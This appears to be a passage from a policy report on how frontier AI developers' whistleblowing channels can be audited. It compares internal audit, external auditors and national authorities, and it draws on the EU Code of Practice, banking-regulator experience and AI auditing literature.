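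The FCA expected banks to give their boards an annual report even if they had few cases. It found that the reports with too little analysis tended to come from banks with few cases. Reports from these banks need more analysis, because a board learns least from a nearly empty register and so depends more on other evidence.

People outside the company face the same problem with less information. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incident at Anthropic or OpenAI since its previous review that summer. This could mean that their channels worked, that nobody used them, or that everyone kept quiet.

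### Who could do the checking

| | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Best: knows the systems and is there all year | Weakest: works for the company, and cannot judge a channel that it runs |
| External auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Better, but the company chooses and pays the auditor |
| National authority | Legal powers, usually only after a sign of a breach | Strongest |

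Internal audit has the advantage that it can start immediately. Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice already assigns someone at each signatory, often the head of internal audit, to give the board assurance about risk processes. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give people in such roles staff, money and access to information, according to the European Commission.

Internal audit is often part of the channel it would have to check. The *Research report* from the Chartered IIA, the UK's professional body for internal auditors, found that nearly 60% of heads of internal audit act as a route for whistleblowing in their organisations. The accountancy body ACCA says internal audit can either handle reports or give the board assurance about how the company handles them, but not both.

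Where internal audit handles reports, an external auditor is the natural choice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes reviews in which an independent outsider checks whether a company follows an internal policy, a standard or a law. It focuses on safety frameworks, but a company could add its reporting channel to such a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors can verify information too sensitive to publish, and that they should measure companies against relevant standards as well as the companies' own claims. Both points apply to channels, because case files are too sensitive to publish and a company could follow a policy that promises little and still break the law.

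An outside accounting firm can check whether deadlines were met and read access logs, but judging whether an investigator should have accepted a thin risk assessment requires someone who understands model evaluations. In banking, some firms commissioned whistleblowing charities to review their channels, and staff may answer a charity more frankly than an accounting firm.

An authority has the strongest power to check compliance because it can insist on seeing a file, but it has the fewest opportunities to do so. In Ireland and Germany, it generally needs a sign of a breach first. A company that kept its own test results could at least answer quickly when an authority asked.

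A large provider should probably have internal audit run the timing, access and record tests every year, as long as internal audit does not run the channel, and have an outside auditor read the files about AI Act breaches. Both should report to the board, because a finding might delay the executives' own release. The Chartered IIA's *Board briefing* advises boards to require independent assurance that whistleblowing procedures work. A provider with 60 workers may have no internal audit department and only two reports a year, so it could pay an outsider to read both.

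Suppose the outside auditor finds that a compliance officer closed the engineer's report without asking anyone for the assessment, and the board does nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators who work inside AI developers, proposes that serious findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. It acknowledges that the last step may be hard to agree on while such assessments are voluntary, because a developer can hire someone less demanding. It therefore also recommends that contracts preserve the evaluators' right to report. In the EU, an auditor who finds a breach of the AI Act this way has learned of it through work, and so can report it to the AI Office with the same protection as the engineer.
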